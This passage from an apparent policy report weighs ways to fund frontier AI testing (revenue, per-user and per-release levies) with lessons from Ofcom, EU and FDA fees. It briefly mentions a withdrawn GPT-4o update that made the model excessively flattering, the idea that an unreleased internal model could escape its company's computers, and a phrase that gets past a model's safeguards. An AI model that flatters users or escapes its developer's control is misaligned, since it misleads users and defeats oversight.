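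The definition also covers all AI, not only frontier models. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns the driverless-car company Waymo, and Waymo's research would count if the two are affiliates. For a levy, the law should limit the base to general-purpose models and the research that supports them. As with a compute levy, it should exclude spending on evaluation, and on security too, so that careful developers don't owe more.

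The definition of an affiliate also needs revision, because it refers to control "through an intermediary", which read literally may leave out a subsidiary that a company controls directly. A levy should cover both directly and indirectly controlled subsidiaries but ignore payments within the group, so that a company doesn't pay twice when one subsidiary bills another. It should also exclude a provider's spending on chips that it rents to another developer, because the levy already counts the rent that developer pays.

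The levy's timing is easier to fix. The definition counts a purchase in full when the company pays for it or incurs the cost. A developer that buys $15 billion of chips would therefore have a very large levy base in the first year and a much smaller one in the next two, while a developer that rents at $5 billion a year would have a steady base. Charging the levy each year on average annual spending over the previous three years would spread the purchase over three years.

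An auditor could start from the research costs and capital spending in the company's published accounts, and make the company justify everything it subtracts. Companies already produce similar records to claim research tax credits, though for the levy they would want a low total instead of a high one. Such an audit could easily cost several hundred thousand dollars. That is reasonable for a developer that owes $30 million, but not for one that owes $100,000, so smaller developers would need a simpler charge.

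## Can the levy be charged on revenue from frontier models?

A levy on model revenue would be fairly easy to collect from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell little besides access to their models. It would be much harder to calculate for Google and Meta, which build models into products that earn money in other ways. Revenue is a reasonable guide to what a developer can afford but a poor one to how much testing its models need, because revenue can grow tenfold in a year while the number of releases hardly changes.

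### The case for revenue

Companies already have to measure their revenue, and auditors check it. Anthropic applied in October 2026 to list its shares, and its filing shows revenue of $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4.585 billion for 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). OpenAI's filing is still confidential, but audited documents that the Financial Times verified show revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025 (杨, 2026, *OpenAI财务数据*).

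The rate could be very low. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives annualised revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, of more than $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Raising $60 million from them would take about 0.057% of their combined revenue, with Anthropic owing about $37 million and OpenAI about $23 million.

Engineering choices also have less effect on what a developer owes under a levy on revenue. A developer that replaces pretraining with reinforcement learning reduces its charge under some compute levies, but its customers still pay for the finished model. The same is true if it keeps a large teacher model private and sells smaller models distilled from it.

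A levy on revenue would grow with a model's use, as a charge on inference would. Most tests cost no more for a popular model, but some of an evaluator's work, such as investigating incidents that customers report, may increase with use.

### Which revenue comes from the model?

Nearly all the revenue of a laboratory that sells only models counts as frontier model revenue. A group that uses its models in search, advertising or office software has to decide how much of that income to attribute to the models. A levy could apply to the group's entire revenue, to direct model sales only, or to direct sales plus a fair share of the revenue from other products.

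Suppose a laboratory earns $40 billion a year from selling access to its models. A larger group earns $400 billion, including $10 billion from selling models and $200 billion from search advertising. Its model writes the answers to 15% of searches, so the group attributes 15% of search revenue, or $30 billion, to the model. With these invented figures, a $60 million levy would fall as follows:

| Rule | Laboratory's base | Group's base | Laboratory pays | Group pays |
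|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-group revenue | $40 billion | $400 billion | $5.5 million | $54.5 million |
| Direct model sales | $40 billion | $10 billion | $48 million | $12 million |
| Direct sales plus a fair share | $40 billion | $40 billion | $30 million | $30 million |

Whole-group revenue is the simplest to check, and a company can't reduce it by moving sales between subsidiaries. But a levy on it would also apply to business unrelated to AI. SpaceX's acquisition of xAI, for example, would by itself have raised the charge for the same models, because the combined group also sells rocket launches and satellite internet.

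A charge on direct sales avoids that problem, and auditors can get most of what they need from invoices. However, the charge favours companies that bundle their models with other products. A software company could stop selling its AI assistant separately, include it in an office package and raise the price of the package. It would earn as much as before and report no direct model sales.

The direct-sales base would also come largely from two companies. Every other dedicated model developer, including Mistral and the Chinese laboratories, had annualised revenue below $1 billion in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. Google and Meta are not dedicated model developers, so their payments would depend heavily on the attribution rule.

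The third rule is the fairest in principle, but its result depends on how revenue is attributed to the model. In the example, the group counted searches. If it instead ran an experiment and found that search revenue would fall by 4% without the model, it would attribute $8 billion to the model and pay about $19 million in total. If it used the model's share of the cost of running search, say 30%, it would attribute $60 billion and pay about $38 million. A company could defend any of these methods, and the highest bill would be about twice the lowest.

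### How Ofcom attributes revenue

In 2026, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, started charging large online services fees based on part of their revenue. The Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online services to protect users from illegal and harmful content, makes large services cover the cost of regulating them. *Online safety fees* (Ofcom, 2025) explains that Ofcom divides this cost among providers according to their "qualifying worldwide revenue".

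Qualifying worldwide revenue includes only revenue from the parts of a service where people may encounter content posted by users, search results or pornography. Ofcom chose this narrower base instead of all of a company's revenue, as SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025) explains. If income comes only partly from those parts, the company must divide it on a "just and reasonable" basis.

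Ofcom lets companies choose how to divide their revenue, but asks them to explain why they chose their method over the alternatives and to supply the calculations. A useful test in its guidance is whether the company would have earned the money without the regulated part of the service. If not, some or all of that revenue should count, even if a service outside the Act received it. For AI, this would include the extra revenue from charging more for an office package that includes an assistant.

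The fee applies only to providers with at least £250 million of qualifying revenue. The technology secretary accepted this threshold in November 2025 (Kendall 2025, *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*). Providers that earn less than £10 million from UK users are exempt. Ofcom considered it disproportionate to charge them as much as companies with a large British business, according to CMS's *Online Safety Act*.

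Before collecting companies' figures, Ofcom suggested they plan for a rate of 0.02% to 0.03% in 2026–27, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window*. At those rates, a provider with £10 billion of qualifying revenue would owe £2 million to £3 million. Ofcom has since set the final percentage and sent the first invoices in October 2026. It carries any surplus or shortfall into the following year's calculation.

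The exemption depends only on UK revenue, but the fee is charged on worldwide revenue. A provider that earns £300 million worldwide and £9 million in the UK owes nothing. If its UK revenue rises to £10 million, it pays on the full £300 million, which comes to £60,000 to £90,000 at the planning rates. An AI levy could use worldwide revenue for the same practical reason, since the fund could then calculate each developer's share without working out where every customer was.

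Most of the difficulties Ofcom has reported concern evidence. More than 40 providers notified it that they were liable. Some left out information that its guidance recommended, and Ofcom used its legal powers to demand more. It now reminds companies to list all their regulated services, show which revenue they counted and explain any difference from their published accounts. A senior manager must also declare that the evidence is accurate and complete.

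An AI levy would have perhaps five main payers instead of more than 40, so its staff could examine each return closely. But each return might be harder to check, because the same model can support search, advertising, cloud services and office software. The fund would do better to choose one method of attributing revenue to models for each kind of product than to let every company choose its own. For example, it could measure the share of searches that a model answers and the extra price customers pay for software with an assistant.

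### The same sale in two sets of accounts

Ofcom lets companies report revenue gross or net, depending on how they normally present it in their accounts. The same rule for frontier developers would charge some on gross revenue and others on net, because their accounts already differ in this way.

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell models through cloud providers. Under American accounting rules, a company that controls the service delivered to the customer is the principal and records the full price. A company that only arranges the sale is an agent and records only its commission. Anthropic treats itself as the principal in its cloud sales, while OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for models sold through Azure (The Decoder, *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*).

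The two companies also have different deals with their cloud partners. Amazon and Google took about 16 cents of each dollar that Anthropic sold through them in 2025, according to a Reuters calculation cited in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026). Semafor reports that OpenAI receives 20 cents of each dollar that customers spend through a cloud partner, although such percentages vary. The next table applies these figures to a customer who spends $100.

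| | Anthropic through Amazon or Google | OpenAI through Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Cloud provider keeps | $16 | $80 |
| Developer keeps | $84 | $20 |
| Developer reports as revenue | $100 | $20 |

Under Ofcom's approach, Anthropic's base would be five times OpenAI's for the same sale. Measuring both companies' revenue on a net basis would reduce the gap, but Anthropic's base would still be more than four times OpenAI's. The two bases would be equal only if the levy were charged on the price the customer pays.

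Cloud sales supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). In 2025, Amazon and Google handled about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's sales and kept about $351 million. Subtracting those fees would lower Anthropic's revenue for the year by 7.7%. This is in line with a source's estimate to Axios that net accounting would reduce Anthropic's current figure by 6% to 10%.

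Moving OpenAI to gross accounting would make a larger difference. A person familiar with the numbers told Semafor that it could add as much as $8 billion to OpenAI's annualised revenue. If that estimate still holds, OpenAI's levy base could rise from $40 billion to $48 billion. Its share of a $60 million levy would then rise from about $23 million to $25.5 million, and Anthropic's would fall by the same amount.

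OpenAI has told investors and employees that Anthropic's accounting method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that it follows the accounting rules as the principal in the sale. Both companies' methods can be legitimate. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model could reach different conclusions. A levy can avoid this dispute by charging the developer on the price the customer pays, whichever company records the sale.

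OpenAI could calculate that price by dividing its cut by its agreed percentage, so a $20 cut at 20% means a price of $100. The fund would then have to exclude the sale from Microsoft's levy base to avoid counting it twice.

This rule would also prevent a developer from reducing its levy by making the cloud provider the principal. Anthropic would have little reason to do this shortly before listing its shares, because it would save less than $3 million of a $37 million bill and lower the revenue it reports to investors. But contracts change for many reasons, and the levy shouldn't change with them if customers are still buying the same service.

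### Models that earn no direct revenue

An open-weight model such as Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, may earn its developer little or nothing. A levy on direct sales would count what Kimi's developer, Moonshot, earned from selling access to the model, but not what Cursor earned from the coding tool it built on Kimi. The levy could also apply to Cursor if its further training of the model made it a frontier developer. If a bank downloaded Kimi and ran it on its own computers, there might be no sale to charge.

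Open-weight models can take as much work to test as closed ones, and perhaps more. Once a developer has published the parameters, it can't withdraw them if somebody finds a flaw, which is a strong reason to test thoroughly beforehand. A levy on revenue would raise no money for that work from a developer that gave its model away and sold nothing else.

A just-and-reasonable share could include some indirect income. If Meta published a model and also used it to recommend videos or place advertisements, the levy could count part of that revenue. But a nonprofit funded by grants would have little revenue to attribute to a model it released, and users who downloaded the model for free would not appear in its accounts.

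Models that developers use only internally raise a similar problem. An internal model might help write the next model's training code, and its value might appear in revenue a year later or never. METR's study of catastrophic risk covered internal models, so evaluators already do work that a levy on those models' revenue would not fund. A minimum annual charge or a direct bill to the developer for each assessment could cover some of that work.

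### The EU's fee and its profit cap

The European Commission charges very large online platforms and search engines an annual fee for supervising them under the EU's Digital Services Act. It calculates the fee from each service's average number of monthly users, according to SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees* (2025). The Act limits each provider's fee to 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous financial year. Net income is revenue minus all costs, including interest and tax.

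In effect, a provider pays the smaller of two amounts:

fee = the smaller of (its share of the costs based on users) and (0.05% × net income)

Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reported that Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024. The cap allows a fee that large only if a provider's net income is at least €22 billion. A provider that makes a loss owes nothing, however many users it has.

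Charging an AI levy per user would divide it between companies very differently from charging it on revenue. More than 900 million people used OpenAI's ChatGPT each week in 2026, according to 杨. Anthropic had around 40 million smaller customers and about 11,900 larger ones, which provided 74% of its revenue in the year to September, according to Sacra. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, but OpenAI would probably pay most of a per-user levy even though Anthropic has more revenue.

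Counting AI users would also be difficult. If a company with 50,000 employees buys Claude, the fund could count one customer or 50,000 users. If a travel company builds a chatbot on Claude, Anthropic may not know how many people talk to it. The fund would need a rule for each case, and companies have good reason to contest a rule that raises their levy.

Meta and TikTok contested the EU's method of counting users. On September 10, 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their 2023 fees, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). The Commission had set out the method in an implementing decision, which applies existing rules. The Court held that the method was an essential part of the fee and belonged in a delegated act, as Digital Policy Alert's *General Court issued ruling annulling European Commission's decision setting Meta's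 supervisory fee* explains. A delegated act adds to the law itself, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments can object to it.

The companies still had to pay. Brussels Signal quotes the judges as finding no error in the obligation to pay. The judges kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, so that the Commission could adopt a lawful method and issue new decisions.

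The ruling has no force in the United States, but New York could face a similar dispute. The RAISE Act requires developers to pay "pro rata" shares but doesn't specify how to calculate them. If the Department of Financial Services first disclosed its method in an invoice, a developer could challenge the charge by arguing that the department had not made a proper rule. The department would be safer publishing the base, the counting method and worked examples as a regulation before sending the first invoice.

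### Large revenue and large losses

Meta and TikTok also argued that the EU's method was unfair to profitable companies because it exempted loss-making platforms with many users, according to Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025). They did not win on that ground, but the objection would be much stronger for frontier AI, because some of the largest developers report huge losses.

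OpenAI had a net loss of $38.5 billion in 2025. Anthropic's was about $42 billion, and *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) attributes $34 billion of that to an accounting charge. Under a cap like the EU's, neither company would pay anything the following year. If the fund spread the shortfall across the other payers, profitable groups such as Google and Meta would pay to test ChatGPT and Claude. If it didn't, evaluators would lose most of their expected income.

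Anthropic's losses show why net income is an especially bad test of whether a developer can afford the levy. Investors hold notes that they can convert into Anthropic shares. The notes rose in value with the company, and under accounting rules Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. Rijo reports that such revaluations made up $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company's cash flow over the same period was positive, at $3.9 billion.

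The table applies a 0.05% cap to four measures of Anthropic's finances for that half-year.

| Measure | Amount | Most that Anthropic could owe |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | –$80.7 billion | $0 |
| Operating income | –$693 million | $0 |
| Cash flow | $3.9 billion | $1.95 million |
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $8.1 million |

Operating income leaves out most of the effects of financing, so it reflects the business better, but it can still change sign from one quarter to the next. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, but a larger loss in the first quarter left it with a loss for the half-year. A cap based on operating income would allow a charge of about $487,000 for the second quarter alone and nothing for the half-year.

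Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Sacra puts the operating loss for the same period at $1.26 billion. The company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could easily pay a levy of tens of millions.

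OpenAI's losses come mainly from its spending. In the third quarter of 2026 it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to 观点新媒体's *OpenAI第三季度收入增至100亿美元 运营亏损升至109亿美元* (2026). At that pace, a $23 million levy would add only about 0.05% to its annual operating loss, so the losses are a weak reason to exempt it. A company that chooses to spend more than it earns on developing frontier models can reasonably be expected to pay for testing them.

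A cap is still useful because a small developer might not be able to afford an equal or per-assessment charge. It would be better to base the cap on revenue than on profit, because a profit-based cap would give growing companies a reason to spend more, or to time their costs, to stay unprofitable on paper. With a cap of 0.1% of revenue, a developer with $100 million in sales would owe at most $100,000, while OpenAI and Anthropic would pay their full shares of a $60 million levy.

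### How closely revenue follows the cost of testing

Like a fixed charge on compute, a fixed percentage of revenue would soon collect too much. A levy of 0.057% would have raised about $23,000 from Anthropic in 2023, $220,000 in 2024 and $2.6 million in 2025. At the company's September 2026 rate of sales, it would raise $37 million a year.

Apportionment controls the total, but each company's share can still change quickly. The next table divides $60 million a year between OpenAI and Anthropic according to their reported revenue.

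| Revenue used | OpenAI pays | Anthropic pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $54 million | $6 million |
| 2025 | $44 million | $16 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $22 million | $38 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic each had three main releases in 2024, but OpenAI would have paid nearly ten times as much on that year's revenue. Less than two years later, Anthropic would pay most of the levy. Some of the difference comes from gross versus net accounting, but most of it reflects which company's products were selling better.

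The size of the levy therefore depends heavily on which year's revenue is used. Ofcom used 2024 revenue to calculate its 2026–27 fees, which works well enough for established online platforms. An AI levy with the same delay would have charged Anthropic $6 million in a year when a levy on its current revenue would have charged $38 million. The fund could instead use revenue from the most recent four quarters, then correct the bill once auditors had approved the annual accounts.

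Under a fixed rate, the evaluators' income would also depend on a few large customers. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and most of the company's large customers reportedly have no long-term contracts. If one of those two had left, Anthropic's levy would have fallen by up to 12% with no change in the number of models to test.

A model that needs more testing can earn less revenue. A developer might withhold a model because it is good at breaking into computer networks, and so earn nothing from it. That model could need months of expert testing, while an older, safer one earned billions. Similarly, if a developer halves its prices and sells the same number of tokens, its revenue halves but its models are no easier to evaluate.

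Revenue is better suited to the annual part of a two-part fee than to the charge for each assessment. Nobody can say precisely how much each developer contributes to the need for a secure laboratory, so it is sensible to divide the cost by ability to pay. For each assessment, the evaluator can record the hours and tokens it used and charge the developer for them.

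## Should each model release carry its own fee?

Charging a fee for each release is the most direct way to make developers pay for the testing their models need, but the fee should cover only the extra cost of each assessment. An annual charge would have to cover the remaining costs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged companies for reviewing new medicines since the 1990s, and it now gets only a fifth of that fee income from applications.

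### The case for a release fee

A developer that releases five models usually makes more work for evaluators than one that releases two. Under a release fee it also pays more, regardless of how it trained the models or how well they sell. OpenAI and Anthropic would have paid the same amount in release fees in 2024, but different amounts under a levy on revenue.

The fund's income would also rise in busy years, when evaluators need more money. But if the release fee is the only charge, income rises and falls much faster than cost. In the earlier example, 28 assessments at $1 million each plus $50 million in shared costs come to $78 million, so the fund would have to charge about $2.8 million per release. The table compares this with a two-part fee, which raises $50 million through annual charges and $1 million from each release.

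| Releases in the year | Cost | Income from a single release fee | Income from a two-part fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | $64 million | $39 million | $64 million |
| 28 | $78 million | $78 million | $78 million |
| 56 | $106 million | $156 million | $106 million |

The two-part fee matches the cost exactly only because the example assumes that the fund knows what an assessment costs. Even if the fund estimated that cost poorly, the two-part fee would track it better than a single fee that also has to pay for laboratories and permanent staff.

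### How drug companies came to pay for reviews

Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) in 1992 to reduce a backlog of applications and give companies faster decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* reports that the act is generally considered to have worked, because the FDA hired more reviewers and shortened its reviews. Fees paid for 7% of the drug review programme in the 1993 fiscal year and 71% in 2019, according to FDA slides.

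At first, drug companies paid the FDA a fee for each application, an annual fee for each manufacturing site and an annual fee for each product. Each type of fee had to supply a third of total fee revenue, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Reauthorization Act of 2017 (FDARA, P.L. 115-52)* (2017) explains. Companies also paid for some supplements, which are requests to change an approved drug, for example by adding a new use.

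Congress abolished the supplement fee from fiscal year 2018 and replaced the site and product fees with one annual "program fee" for each product. The program fee now supplies 80% of total fee revenue and application fees supply 20%. The FDA wanted income that was more predictable and simpler to collect. BioPharm International's *Manufacturers Face Major Changes Under PDUFA VI* adds that supplement fees were difficult to administer and raised little money, and that dropping them was a way to encourage manufacturers to update drug labels.

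Some observers also worried that the annual fee would lead companies to stop selling older drugs that barely made a profit, according to PharmExec's *Major Changes Ahead Drug User Fees*. Congress limited program fees to five per approved application so that the charge would not discourage therapies that come in many versions. An annual charge on each AI model still on sale could similarly lead developers to withdraw old models that some customers rely on. Charging the developer instead of each model would avoid this.

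### How the FDA sets its fees

The FDA works out how much money it needs before it sets any fee. The table shows the calculation from the agency's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), with rounded amounts.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base amount in the law | $1,434.4 million |
| Inflation | $72.2 million |
| Hiring and retaining staff | $4.0 million |
| Change in workload | $0 |
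| Additional staff under the 2022 renewal | $4.9 million |
| Change to the operating reserve | $0 |
| Additional direct costs | $40.6 million |
| Total | $1,556.0 million |

The inflation adjustment treats pay and other costs separately. Pay and benefits per FDA employee rose by an average of 5.45% a year over three years, and they made up about 63% of the programme's cost. Consumer prices in the Washington area rose by 4.32% a year, and the formula applies that rate to the other 37%:

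(5.45% × 0.63) + (4.32% × 0.37) ≈ 5.03%

An AI fund could use the same method but would need a third component for computing, whose cost can move very differently from wages or consumer prices.

The FDA's workload adjustment has four steps. The agency uses statistical models to forecast how many submissions will arrive, then uses records of staff time to convert the forecast into a number of employees. Managers judge whether the agency could hire and use those people, and the agency converts the remaining staff need into dollars. For 2026, the models predicted 127 new applications at the FDA's main drug centre, up from 115 in 2024, but the agency decided that its expected income could pay for any extra staff. By October 2022, managers had overruled the formula every time except once, according to Citeline's *US FDA User Fee Staffing*.

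The reserve adjustment depends on how many weeks of work the FDA could pay for with unspent fees. For 2026, the FDA had to raise fees if the reserve was below 10 weeks and cut them if it was above 14. A week of work cost $29.1 million. The FDA expected to hold $299.6 million, enough for 10.3 weeks, so it made no adjustment.

The FDA then divides the total:

application fee = 20% of the total ÷ expected applications = $311.2 million ÷ 66.469 = $4,682,003

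program fee = 80% of the total ÷ expected number of program fees = $1,244.8 million ÷ 2,815 = $442,213

An applicant pays half the fee for an application that doesn't need clinical data, and it counts as half an application. For 2027, the full application fee fell slightly to $4,600,753 and the program fee to $416,857, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*.

The FDA uses a ten-year average to estimate how many applications it will receive, and that estimate has been too high lately. It received the equivalent of 82 full fee-paying applications in 2015, but only 45 in 2022 and 53 in 2024. If it received as few in 2026 as in 2024, application fees would raise $61 million less than planned, about 4% of the programme's total fee income. If the programme charged only application fees, each would be about $23 million, and the same drop in applications would reduce fee income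 by $307 million, or a fifth.

A long average would err in the opposite direction for AI, because releases have become more frequent. OpenAI and Anthropic made an average of 7.3 main releases a year between 2023 and 2025, but 11 in 2025. A per-release fee based on that average would have collected 50% too much in 2025. An AI fund should probably ask developers for their release plans and correct the bill afterwards.

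The FDA waives the fee for a small business's first application. It can also waive or reduce fees to protect public health, or when a fee would be a significant barrier to innovation. If it refuses to accept an application for review, it returns 75% of the fee. If it reviews a drug but doesn't approve it, the company can apply again without a second fee. An AI fund could likewise let a developer who fixes a problem have the model retested without paying again.

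### What counts as a separate application

When each application carries a fee, companies can save money by combining several products in one application. The FDA issued guidance in 2004 to prevent this. Products with different active ingredients need separate applications. Products that patients take by different routes, such as a pill and an injection, generally do too. Several strengths of the same pill can share an application.

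The annual program fee limits how much companies save by combining products. It applies to each strength, up to five, so a company that puts three strengths in one application pays one application fee but three program fees.

Supplements have proved harder to deal with. A company pays no application fee for a drug that treats only a rare disease (an "orphan drug" in law). Since 2018, it has also been able to add a common disease later through a free supplement, so the drug reaches a large market without the company ever paying an application fee. There are about 2.5 such cases a year, according to minutes of a January meeting (FDA, 2026). The FDA wanted to charge for these supplements because exceptions raise everyone else's fees. Patient groups feared that this would weaken the incentive to develop drugs for rare diseases, and some participants doubted that the small sum justified the extra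 administration.

The drug companies may not have planned to avoid the fee, since many drugs turn out to have further uses. But an AI developer could deliberately do something similar by releasing a model that only answers questions, qualifying for a low fee, and adding the ability to write and run code a month later in a free update.

### What the payers negotiated

The FDA's power to collect these fees expires in September 2027. The agency renegotiates the programme with industry every five years and must send the next agreement to Congress by January 15, 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). The proposed terms would cut the base amount by $48.3 million, limit the workload adjustment and lower the maximum reserve. In *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026), BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, presents the lower base as an improvement in financial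 predictability and accountability.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) explains that companies would pay half the application fee if their data included an early-stage US trial that began after October 1, 2027. Only American companies could get the small-business waiver. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reported that industry had persuaded the FDA to offer the half-price fee, a discount worth about $2 million, instead of imposing a $10 million penalty on companies that first tested a drug in people overseas.

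The agreement would also close most of the gap for orphan drugs by charging half an application fee for the first supplement that adds a common disease. According to minutes from the FDA (2026), industry proposed the half fee in March as a compromise and asked that later supplements remain free. At 2027 rates and 2.5 cases a year, the half fee would raise less than $6 million annually.

Congress will decide whether these terms become law, but some have little to do with the cost of a review. Running an early-stage trial in Ohio instead of Australia doesn't halve the work of reviewing an application, and if the FDA has to raise the same total, companies without the discount will pay more. The negotiations also give the companies that pay for reviews a say in the FDA's budget. That would be a larger problem for an AI levy, which would have perhaps five main payers, all with an interest in how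 much testing the fund can afford. An AI levy law should let developers comment on the budget but leave the decision to somebody else, and it should stay in force without Congress having to renew it.

### Approvals close to the deadline

In exchange for the fees, the FDA agreed to review most applications by a target date. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) tested whether these deadlines affected the quality of the agency's decisions. It compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times.

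The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. They had 4.4 times the odds of receiving a black-box warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label, and 3.3 times the odds that the manufacturer would stop selling at least one form of the drug. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the withdrawal estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

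FDA staff responded that the data contained errors and that they found no significant link after correcting them. But in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and Nall again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. They also found signs that deadlines cut short the FDA's late discussions with its outside advisers.

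Neither study was an experiment. Reviewers may approve simple cases early and need the full time for drugs with real problems, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody rushed. But then the hardest cases should miss the deadline, and the 2008 study counted those in its comparison group. The evidence for a deadline effect is suggestive, but the dispute over the data is a good reason not to rely on the effect's exact size.

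A release fee could lead to the same pressure. A developer that has paid for an assessment will want to know when it will end, and AI companies plan in weeks rather than the months typical of drug companies. OpenAI's blueprint would go further and allow a release if the government's evaluators missed their deadline. A better approach is in the proposed PDUFA renewal, which would let the FDA extend its deadline once, by three months, to give a company time to resolve manufacturing problems found in an inspection. An AI evaluator should have a similar right, or at least be able to publish a list of the tests it didn't finish.

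### What should count as a release?

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, defines most of what would count as a model release. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or one with a "substantial modification". Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. A substantial modification is a significant change in the model's deployment that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, publishing its parameters and adding a feature. A Commerce Department official would write more detailed criteria within 180 days.

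Congress could make the same event trigger the fee, so that the developer would have one decision to make and one date to report. A developer that hid a release to save $1 million would also have failed to publish its report, for which the bill's maximum penalty is $1 million a day.

The definition would need two changes for a levy. First, a modification counts only if it makes an assessment necessary, and under the bill each developer describes its own process for deciding that. A company shouldn't decide for itself whether it owes a fee. Second, the definition covers how a developer deploys a model but doesn't clearly cover further training. A developer could retrain a model, sell it under the same name with the same features, and argue that it is neither new nor substantially modified.

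The following rule would cover both cases.

| Event | Example | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| New model | A developer offers newly trained parameters to customers | A full assessment |
| Substantial modification | Further training adds a new skill, or the developer publishes the parameters | The tests that the change affects |
| New tool access | An existing model gains control of a web browser | The tests that the tool affects |
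| Silent update | The developer changes the model behind an existing name | Nothing, unless a short test finds a material difference |

New tool access needs its own row because it may not change the model's parameters. A model that can only describe how to break into a network becomes more dangerous when it can run the commands, so an evaluator has to test the model and its tools together.

Developers often update models silently, and these updates can matter. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o without changing its name, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The fund could require developers to log every change to a model on sale and let the evaluator run a short automated test before and after it. A test like the hypothetical one that cost $25,000 to run would be enough. If the scores moved by more than a set amount, the developer would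 owe a fee for a larger assessment. The evaluator would have to keep some questions secret and replace them often, or developers could learn to keep the scores steady.

### Ways to avoid a release fee

A developer that planned three upgrades could combine them into one release and pay for one assessment instead of three. Under a two-part fee, this would do the fund little harm, because the evaluator would also carry out two fewer assessments. Under the single fee of $2.8 million, the fund would save about $2 million in testing but lose $5.6 million in income, and other developers would have to cover the gap in shared costs.

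The largest developers have little reason to delay a release to avoid a $1 million fee. OpenAI's annualised revenue is about $40 billion, so it earns $1 million roughly every 13 minutes, and delaying a better model by even a day could easily cost it more than the fee. A developer with $100 million in annual revenue has more reason to delay, because the fee equals almost four days of its revenue.

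Developers could also merge releases by launching a whole family of models at once, since they often sell a large, a medium and a small model under one name. A rule for this case could follow the FDA's approach to active ingredients. Each separately trained set of parameters would need its own assessment, but settings that only change how long a model reasons would not, because they would be treated like different strengths of the same drug. The small model might still qualify for a lower fee, since the evaluator could skip the hardest tests if the model failed easier ones.

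When a developer calls a new model an update, the fund loses the fee but the evaluator still has to do the work. Model names are not a reliable guide, because a company can give a minor change a new number or keep an old number for a major one. The fund should classify each release by what changed: how much training the developer added, which tools the model can use, who can access it, and how its scores moved in the short test.

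When a model is released through staged previews, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was, the fee should fall due when outsiders first use it and should cover later stages unless the model changes materially. Charging for each stage would be excessive if the model barely changed, but waiting for the last one would let a developer sell a "preview" for months before paying. The FRONTIER Act excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating a model. That is sensible for a few dozen testers, but a developer shouldn't be able to describe a million customers as evaluators. Limiting how many outside users the exclusion can cover, and making any paid access trigger the fee, would prevent this.

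The fourth way is not to release the model. Axios reported on November 24, 2026, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Their concern was safety, and no company would give up the revenue from a model to save $1 million. But a fund that charged only for releases would lose the fee whatever the reason, and the unreleased model might be the developer's most dangerous. Even without outside customers, it could write code for the next model or escape from the company's computers.

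Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, assessments of the largest developers would cover their internal use of frontier models, and large developers would have to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. A levy could use those summaries to charge for an internal model once the developer used it for anything except the model's own training and testing, such as writing the company's software. If the developer later released the same model, it would pay only for the tests that outside access made necessary.

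Internal use would be much harder for an inspector to spot than a public launch. Training records could help, because a developer that finished a large training run and released nothing would have to explain what happened to the model. Evaluators with permanent access to the company would probably know anyway. The annual charge matters most for internal use, since the developer owes it even if it hides an internal model or releases nothing all year.

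### Would a fee discourage small updates?

A high fee on every change would discourage useful updates. Suppose a developer finds that a certain phrase gets past a model's safeguards and can fix this with an hour of extra training. If the fix costs $1 million in fees, the developer has a reason to wait and combine it with the next upgrade, leaving the model vulnerable in the meantime. Congress dropped the FDA's fee for supplements to drug applications, which include safety changes to labels, partly to encourage label updates.

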